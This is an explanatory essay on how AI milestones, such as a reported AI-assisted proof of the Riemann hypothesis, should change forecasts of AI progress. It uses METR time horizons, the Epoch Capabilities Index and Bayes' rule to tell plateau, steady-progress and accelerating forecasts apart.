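# How AI milestones change forecasts of AI progress, and how to tell a plateau forecast from a steady-progress forecast

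## Milestones, trends and forecast dates

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do and when. As evidence, they use single achievements, such as solving a famous problem or winning a contest, and measurements that researchers repeat on successive models over several years. They disagree about how much a single achievement should change a forecast.

A recent proof shows how much a milestone can change forecasts. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A week earlier, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. The news also moved forecasts about P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can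 quickly check. Traders on a prediction market had put the chance of a resolution before 2028 at 5%, and within about a week they put it above 50%. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi called the new price an overreaction but thought the old 5% had been too low.

### Why smooth progress produces sudden milestones

A *milestone* is a single achievement that either has or has not happened. It has a date but no size. A *trend* is the direction and pace of some measure of ability over many models. A *capability trajectory* is the path of that measure over time.

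The Riemann hypothesis remained unproved for 167 years, until November 19, 2026, and knowing only that it was unproved didn't help anyone judge how close a proof was. Progress towards the proof came in steps. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that a team at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the problem in August, and that the model soon gave up and turned to a related question. On October 6 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes as a stepping stone towards the full result. The full result followed six weeks later.

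A simple formula shows how steady improvement can yield abrupt success. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of an AI model *m* on a benchmark *b* (a standard test) as

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that is near 0% when the test is much too hard, 50% when capability equals difficulty, and near 100% when the test is much too easy. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If capability grew by exactly that amount every year, scores on a hypothetical test with α = 8 could be 0.1%, 10%, 90% and 99.9% in four successive years. Someone watching only the test would see a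 gain of about 10 points, then 80, then about 10 again, even though capability grew at a constant rate.

Real scores rise just as steeply. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, one model scores 8% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, while another model about three points higher on a general capability scale scores 19%. A single famous problem is an extreme case because it is like a test with one question and no partial credit.

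Long tasks add a second mechanism. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and an error at any one of them ruins it. With a 4% chance of error at each step, the whole job succeeds about 2% of the time. Halving the error rate three times, to 0.5%, raises the success rate to 13%, then 37%, then 61%. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin gives a similar explanation for the sudden usefulness of AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own). The public considered OpenAI's GPT-5 a flop in 2025, although it was on the existing trend. A few months later, programmers were astonished by what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do unattended. Wiblin found no breakthrough behind the change, only more data and computing power. Errors had become rare enough that handing a well-specified job to an agent saved time.

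None of this proves that any particular milestone came from smooth progress. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the step from quasi-Riemann to the full proof a "very big leap forward". A real jump in ability would also have turned the "no" into a "yes". Distinguishing a jump from smooth progress requires a measure that can register progress well before and well after the milestone. Most of the discussion focuses on two such measures.

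### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, takes eight hours.

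METR first hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks, over 800 attempts in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates.

AI models then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

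p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes, and the fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and ten-hour tasks 20% of the time.

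By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The estimated doubling time was about seven months, though Ge, Bastani and Bastani dispute the shape of the curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code well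 might need far less time.

The measure is also nearing the longest horizons it can estimate reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of those. The changed task set and new testing software raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. By May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

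### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts many tests on one scale. A single benchmark is useful for a year or two, until it saturates, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and it no longer registers improvement. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks in the index, 41 as of June 2026.

The method fits Ho and colleagues' formula to all the scores at once. Suppose models A and B have scores on an easy test, while B and C have scores on a hard one. B's results link the two tests, so A and C can be placed on the same scale even though they share no test. Their paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no dates, so the steady rise they found in the best models' capability was not built in.

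One number can summarise many abilities up to a point. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields, so a model that ranks high on one test tends to rank high on others. But Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their general capability, and worse on one involving images. A highly specialised system can also get a low index score while being excellent at its speciality.

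The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a straight line on the index would be an exponential curve in hours, so anyone who claims "steady" progress needs to say which scale they are using.

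### What a timeline is

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People usually quote one year, but the forecast itself is a probability distribution over possible dates, with some probability on "never".

The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The *mode* is the single most likely date. The median is often later than the mode because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed by decades, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. The *spread* is how widely the probability is scattered, and is commonly given as the range of dates that holds the middle half of the probability.

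In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for an AI settling a Millennium Prize problem. These are a short list of mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. Reporting only "2035" would have hidden a wide spread, since the middle half of the forecasters' distribution ran from before 2030 to August 2045, and 7% of it lay beyond 2070.

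Two people can share a median and still disagree about almost everything else. The figures in this example are invented.

| Chance that the event has happened by the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 30% |
| 2030 | 18% | 42% |
| 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 98% | 65% |
| 2060 | over 99% | 80% |
| Most likely single year | 2032 | 2028 |

Ana and Ben both have a median forecast of 2032, but Ben thinks the event is fifteen times as likely to happen within two years as Ana does. He also gives a 35% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2040, compared with Ana's 2%. If 2030 ends without the event, Ana's median moves to 2033, while Ben's moves to about 2048 because the years he considered most likely have passed.

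A timeline also needs to specify an exact event. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several that people conflate, including an AI that takes over AI research, an AI that can do all white-collar work and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The detailed conditions can matter as much as the choice of event. The Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge's guidance, and Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, so it is unclear whether the proof settles the question.

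### Who makes the forecasts

The information in a forecast depends partly on how it was obtained. Teams that survey AI researchers ask each respondent either for the probability of an event by certain years or for the years by which that probability reaches certain levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. They then fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves. Few respondents spend long on any one question.

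*Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Researchers hire them and may have them exchange arguments before giving final probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that hiring a team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, and that specialised AI forecasters now do as well or better on conventional questions. Before the Riemann proof, superforecasters working with the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

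Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability distribution, then pool the entries. The crowd can be tiny, and many users do not return to update their forecasts. In January 2025, the Millennium question on Metaculus had 14 forecasters and a median of December 2033. By June 2026 the median was two years later, even though AI had become much better at mathematics in the meantime. In prediction markets, people trade contracts for money instead. A contract might pay one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of roughly 50%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, which keeps prices current but does not ensure that they are accurate.

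Modelling groups calculate a distribution of dates from explicit assumptions, such as how fast time horizons grow and how much AI speeds up AI research. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the project's model. Forecasters still use judgement to set the final dates. In late 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved a median forecast for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

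Company leaders mostly forecast in interviews, and usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 his forecast was 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. A range of years without a probability could be a median, a mode or a hope. Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg is more exact. In September Legg stood by a 50% chance of a "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that his figure was 65% by late November. The Riemann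 proof came between the two statements, though it is unclear how much of the rise it caused. Even Legg's number gives only one point on a distribution, and Ana and Ben show how much the rest of the distribution can vary.

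## What plateau, steady-progress and accelerating forecasts each claim

A timeline gives dates for AI milestones but not the path to them. Someone with a median of 2032 for human-level AI may expect progress to continue at its present rate until then, or to be slow for four years and then speed up. Forecasts of the path come in three main types. In a *plateau forecast*, a named measure of ability levels off near a ceiling. In a *steady-progress forecast*, the measure keeps rising at about its recent rate, on a stated scale. In an *accelerating forecast*, the rate of progress increases.

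### The formulas

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure for making these definitions exact, because it has a true zero and comes in hours. If h<sub>0</sub> is the horizon today, d the doubling time and t the time from now, steady progress means

h(t) = h<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>t/d</sup>.

The forecaster still has to choose d, and "the recent rate" can mean more than one thing. With the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days, so horizons grow sevenfold in a year. Over three years, horizons would grow 35-fold at the first rate and 360-fold at the second.

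The usual formula for a plateau is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

h(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−r(t − t<sub>0</sub>)</sup>).

K is the ceiling, r sets how fast the curve rises early on, and t<sub>0</sub> is the inflection point, when the horizon h reaches half of K and the curve stops steepening. Well before t<sub>0</sub>, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with a doubling time of (ln 2)/r. The proportional growth rate is r(1 − h/K), so it has halved by the inflection point.

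For acceleration, suppose that each doubling takes g times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take d(1 + g + … + g<sup>n−1</sup>), which equals d(g<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(g − 1). Setting this equal to t and solving for n gives

h(t) = h<sub>0</sub> · (1 + (g − 1)t/d)<sup>ln 2/ln g</sup>.

Progress accelerates if g is below 1. With g = 0.9 and a first doubling of seven months, the next doublings take 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who uses the formula also has to say roughly when it stops applying.

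If g is above 1, growth slows but has no ceiling. People often mistake this fourth case for a plateau. With g = 1.3, successive doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. The table compares all four cases for an invented model series that starts at two hours with a seven-month doubling time. The plateau case has a ceiling of 40 hours.

| Horizon in hours after | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
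|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at 40 hours | 5.9 | 14 | 34 | 39 |
| Slower growth (g = 1.3) | 6.0 | 13 | 38 | 82 |
| Steady progress | 6.6 | 22 | 232 | 2,500 |
| Acceleration (g = 0.9) | 6.9 | 32 | 4,100 | formula no longer applies |

After one year, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by only an hour. The slower-growth and plateau forecasts stay close for four years, but after ten years the slower-growth forecast reaches about 240 hours, six times the plateau's ceiling.

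People use "acceleration" to mean a sudden jump, a one-time change to a faster rate, or a rate that keeps rising. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. On three of them, two straight lines fit the data best overall. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for earlier models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. A forecast that the steeper line will continue is a steady-progress forecast at a new pace, while an accelerating forecast predicts that the line will get steeper still.

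### The OECD's scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the same four categories. It draws on evidence up to October 2025, when the best model could complete 137-minute software tasks half the time. The paper extends the trend from there in four ways.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Type of forecast |
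|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | levels off at double the 2025 value | 4 hours | plateau |
| Progress slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 48 hours | slower growth |
| Progress continues | doubling time stays at seven months | 576 hours | steady progress |
| Progress accelerates | each doubling is 10% faster than the last | over 730 hours | acceleration |

The paper lists the middle two horizons as "2 days" and "24 days", but these are 24-hour days, so "24 days" means 576 hours, or more than three months of work at 40 hours a week. Hobbs and colleagues stop every extrapolation at one month, or about 730 hours, because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. The cut-off hides how far apart the last two scenarios are. Without it, the accelerating formula would give tens of thousands of hours by mid-2030.

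The paper calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", but the forecast date depends heavily on it. By the paper's calculations, AI would reach or exceed human level on most cognitive abilities in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. The paper assigns no probabilities to the four scenarios and concludes that the evidence can't rule any of them out.

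For software, at least, the stall scenario has since failed. In February 2026, the month the paper came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above four hours. On METR's revised tasks the 2025 starting point is 214 minutes, but double that is about seven hours, still below the 12-hour estimate. A plateau could begin at a higher level, but a forecaster predicting one would have to specify that level.

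The British government published five scenarios in July 2026. They range from slowing progress to take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), so the slowest is closer to the OECD's second scenario than to its first.

### How the scale changes the shape

Whether a forecast counts as a plateau, steady progress or acceleration depends on whether the vertical axis shows hours or doublings. Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. That increase added as many hours as all the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2, but it was one of about fourteen doublings since GPT-2.

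A percentage score can make continuing progress look like a plateau, because it has to flatten near 100% however much the models improve. For example, six successive models might have 50% horizons of 15 minutes and then 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 hours. Plotted in hours, these horizons rise more and more steeply, but on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, they form a straight line. If all six models took a test made up only of one-hour tasks, and each model's 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, their scores under METR's formula would be 23%, 50%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 99%. The last two models gain only 5 points and 2 points, although each can handle tasks four times as long as its predecessor could.

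Converting the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, turns the flattening curve back into a straight line. But the conversion also straightens a curve that flattens because of a real ceiling. If a horizon h follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling K of 40 hours, the log-odds of h/K keep rising in a straight line even when the horizon is close to 40 hours and has almost stopped growing.

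Changing the scale of a graph can change the shape of the curve, but it doesn't change whether a model has reached a given level, as long as the models stay in the same order. Plateau forecasters can therefore avoid much of the argument about scales by stating their ceiling as something that models won't be able to do, such as "No model will complete 40-hour tasks half the time before 2030."

Hobbs and colleagues describe their scenario of continued progress on two scales. The software horizon grows about 250-fold, while problem solving rises from level 2 to level 4 on the OECD's five-level scale of AI abilities. The OECD scale ends at level 5, human performance, so even accelerating progress would eventually look flat on it.

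### Four questions for classifying a forecast

Four questions sort most forecasts:

1. What quantity is the forecast about?
2. Is there a ceiling, and why there?
3. By what date does the curve bend?
4. What result in the next year would count against it?

Aircraft are a good test of plateau and steady-progress forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues use passenger planes as their historical example of a plateau. Airliners got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots (930 km/h) because drag increases rapidly near the speed of sound. The airspeed record rose to about 3,500 km/h, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, as new kinds of engine replaced old ones that had reached their limits. A 1960 forecast that aircraft speed would level off at 500 knots would have been right about airliners and wrong about the record. An engineer could have explained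 in advance why drag would limit airliners.

The OECD's stall scenario lists possible reasons for AI progress to halt, but none for it to halt at double the 2025 level. Astral Codex Ten argues that people who forecast a ceiling and claim to understand what drives AI progress should present their model and say how it differs from existing ones. It argues that those who don't claim to understand should say why they expect a trend they can't explain to end about now.

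A plateau forecast is hard to get wrong if it gives no date for the slowdown. All exponential growth in the real world stops eventually, so "this will level off" is true of AI under every forecast in this section, including the accelerating one. Adding a date and a level makes the claim testable. The forecasts are still hard to tell apart after one year. In the first table, all four curves fell between 5.9 and 6.9 hours after a year, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was far wider than that. A forecaster whose curve bends in 2030 may only be able to give a range for next year that also fits a rival's forecast. That forecaster would do well to say so, because next year's result would then give neither of them much reason for confidence.

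### Four claims that are easy to misclassify

A forecast that human-level AI is ten years away is a long timeline, not a plateau forecast. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, cites an article by Helen Toner on sceptics shortening their timelines. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two prominent critics of the current approach to AI, once thought an AI that could replicate a human worker was decades away, if it came at all. They now say about ten years. Steady progress could produce a date like that. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that their most advanced scenario could arrive by 2037 without any acceleration. A forecast can also move its dates later and still predict acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed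 up AI research less before that point.

"Pretraining has hit a wall" is a plateau forecast about one input. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. 80,000 Hours describes how companies expanded pretraining until returns diminished, then turned to training on human feedback, and then to longer reasoning. Each of these can follow its own S-shaped curve while overall ability keeps rising, as happened with successive aircraft engines. A plateau in pretraining therefore implies a plateau in ability only if developers find nothing else to expand. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling (making models bigger and training them on more data), though people often quote its title as a failed forecast about AI in general.

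A benchmark score may stop rising simply because the test is saturated. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can't do in order to find the upper limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. A trend line can also end because nobody has published results for newer models. METR has limited staff and had published no horizon for several later models, including GPT-5.5, when it last updated its list. Marcus thinks people make too much of saturation, because the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if the bar is 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. He is right that there is room, but it is hard to measure. According to METR, measuring a horizon at 99% success would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

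The claim that models are becoming more impressive but not more useful shifts the forecast from capability to usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Both can be true if the tasks used to test models differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways METR's tasks do, and METR's researchers acknowledge them. Software scores every task automatically, the model never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or involve a scarce resource.

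According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, figures from inside AI companies show that AI handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

This gap does not by itself change the type of forecast. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, it would follow the same curve about five doublings later, or about three years at the seven-month rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. If that continues, usefulness will grow more slowly while benchmark horizons keep growing at a steady rate. Four months at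 one company is a short record, but the tasks are in AI research, the work that matters most for an accelerating forecast.

### The best case for each forecast

Few prominent people forecast a plateau in AI ability as a whole. The best case for one explains why a particular method might stall. Hobbs and colleagues report that some experts think today's systems mostly memorise and interpolate, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. Such systems could reach a ceiling, and raising it would require more flexible reasoning learned from less data. Other researchers dispute this account. Marcus has a similar view of language models on their own. He attributes much of the recent progress in coding to conventional software attached to the models, such as tools that run and check code, and he considers unreliability the main unsolved problem. His view allows for continued progress by systems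 that combine language models with conventional software.

Marcus's point about reliability could become a testable plateau forecast. If models stopped becoming more reliable, their 80% horizons would level off while their 50% horizons kept growing. So far METR finds that both have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates, though it hasn't measured those. Ge, Bastani and Bastani published an explicit S-shaped forecast for the 50% horizon early in 2026, and Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model was well above their curve.

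80,000 Hours argued for steady progress in January 2026: "AI has neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall." On this view, every method runs into diminishing returns, and the trend continues because companies keep finding the next one. Public mood swung much more between 2024 and 2026 than the underlying pace changed. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the weak point in this view, that nobody knows whether researchers will find another method in time. METR's fit for models since 2023 provides a way to test the steady-progress view. Its doubling times of 104 to 158 days imply 5-fold to 11-fold growth in a year, so a reliable result well outside that range would count against steady progress. METR's current tasks can't produce a reliable result for the best models.

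The case for acceleration rests on AI speeding up AI research. Better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, and those help even more. If AI eventually does this work without people, the process becomes *recursive self-improvement*. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the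 cause. It said that AI's contribution was growing and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

The 1.9 figure depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI.

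An apparent acceleration may also be a single jump in capability, with no change in the rate of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Claude Mythos, an unusually capable model Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was a single data point and might reflect a one-off increase in training compute. Zvi, who writes the thezvi blog, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with the same rate before and after. He argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule this out, because they continue the steeper trend.

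That is good evidence that the rate of progress at Anthropic has risen, and weaker evidence that it will keep rising. If the index climbs at 1.9 times the old pace for another year, the result will fit a steady-progress forecast that uses the new pace. An accelerating forecaster should expect a higher multiple and state it before the scores come in.

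## How far one milestone should move a forecast

Someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects acceleration will usually disagree about the odds that AI solves a particular problem this year. If AI does solve it, whoever gave the higher odds gains credibility. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to a plateau in AI's mathematical ability, 50% to steady progress and 20% to acceleration. These are *prior* probabilities, the forecaster's beliefs before any news. The forecaster also thinks AI has a 5% chance of solving a particular hard, open problem this year if its ability plateaus, 30% if progress is steady and 60% if progress is accelerating.

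Out of 1,000 possible futures in these proportions, AI reaches a plateau in 300, progresses steadily in 500 and accelerates in 200. A solution arrives this year in 15 of the plateau futures, 150 of the steady-progress futures and 120 of the acceleration futures. Once the solution arrives, the real future must be one of these 285, of which 5% are plateaus, 53% are steady progress and 42% are acceleration.

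In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is its overall probability, here 0.285. In a comparison of two hypotheses P(E) cancels out, which leaves a simpler rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The odds of acceleration against a plateau start at 2 to 3. The solution has a probability of 60% under acceleration and 5% under a plateau, so the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying the starting odds by 12 gives 8 to 1.

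The formula doesn't include how famous a problem is. A much more famous problem might have had a 0.5% chance of being solved under a plateau, 3% under steady progress and 6% under acceleration. Its solution would be ten times as surprising, but the forecaster should still end up with 5%, 53% and 42%, because the ratios between the chances are the same. An easier milestone, with chances of 60%, 90% and 95%, should move the forecast much less, to 22% for a plateau, 55% for steady progress and 23% for acceleration, because even people who expected a plateau thought it would probably happen.

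The forecaster has to estimate these chances and should write them down before the news arrives, because someone who picks them afterwards can justify an update of any size.

### When the milestone doesn't arrive

In 715 of the 1,000 futures, AI fails to solve the hard problem this year. Of those, 285 are plateaus, 350 are steady progress and 80 are acceleration, so a year without a solution should also change the forecast.

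| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| AI solves the hard problem | 5% | 53% | 42% |
| AI doesn't solve it | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| AI reaches the easy milestone | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| AI doesn't reach it | 67% | 28% | 6% |

The forecaster gives the solution a 28.5% chance. The probability of acceleration would rise from 20% to 42% if the solution arrives and fall to 11% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this result *conservation of expected evidence*, and statisticians call it the martingale property of beliefs. Forecasters can expect to change their minds, but if they expect the change to go in a particular direction on average, they already have a reason to revise the forecast.

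The rule allows large changes as long as they are rare. Because P(E | H) can't exceed 1, Bayes' rule implies that news E can multiply the probability of a hypothesis H by at most 1/P(E). The easy milestone had an overall probability of 82%, so its arrival could not have raised the probability of acceleration above 24%, even if acceleration had made the milestone certain. A similar limit applies to prediction markets. If 100 questions each have an accurate price of 5%, about five of the events will happen. If 20 of those prices later reached 50% and were still accurate, about ten of the events would happen, which contradicts the original prices. So at most about one in ten such prices should ever reach 50%.

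Timelines follow the same logic. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being solved in each year that it remains open. At the start of 2026, the average solution date, weighted by probability, is 2035. If 2026 passes without a solution, the average moves to 2036 and the median moves from 2032 to 2033. The two forecasts are consistent, because a 10% chance of 2026 and a 90% chance of an average date of 2036 give an overall average of 2035. A forecaster whose date slips by a year every year may therefore be reasoning correctly. The date slips more slowly for someone who expects the yearly chance to rise steeply, and faster for someone like Ben in the earlier example, who thought the event would come either soon or much later.

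A timeline should move earlier only in response to new evidence, and it is suspicious if it keeps moving earlier. Demis Hassabis moved his AGI forecast earlier twice in 2026, to around 2030 in May and to 2028 or 2029 in October. Tom's Guide quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." If he expects his next revision to be earlier as well, he should move his forecast part of the way now. Two revisions in the same direction don't prove an error, though, and Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents, which was new evidence.

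### Choosing the milestone after the fact

The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster picked one problem in advance. Most commentators instead pick a problem after AI has solved it, out of many that were open, and ask how likely that solution was.

Suppose a forecaster watches 20 problems, and AI has an independent 5% chance of solving each one this year even if its progress is levelling off. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, so the headline "AI solves famous problem" would be likely even during a plateau. If steady progress gives AI a 30% chance on each problem, it will almost certainly solve at least one. The headline is therefore only 1.6 times as probable under steady progress as under a plateau, while AI is six times as likely to solve a particular problem named in advance.

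The probability of exactly one solution out of 20 is 38% on the plateau forecast and 0.7% on the steady-progress forecast. Someone who knows about the 19 failures should therefore move sharply towards a plateau, even though the success alone would move them towards steady progress.

Real milestones are not independent, because a model that can solve one hard problem can often solve others. Successes therefore come in clusters, and the chance of at least one is lower than 64%. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had predicted late in 2025 that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures, and that a few of those it solved might be high-profile (quoted in Live Science, *AI is solving 'impossible'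 math problems*). By that prediction, the release was roughly on schedule, whichever famous conjectures it included, so the low prior probability of solving the Unique Games Conjecture in particular overstates how surprising the release was.

The Riemann hypothesis is much less open to this objection. Understanding AI notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used it as the problem that a dangerously powerful AI might try to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, also distinguishes it from earlier successes, after which a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Some selection remains, since a proof that settled P versus NP would have caused at least as much excitement, but Riemann is one of a handful of candidates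 rather than one of hundreds.

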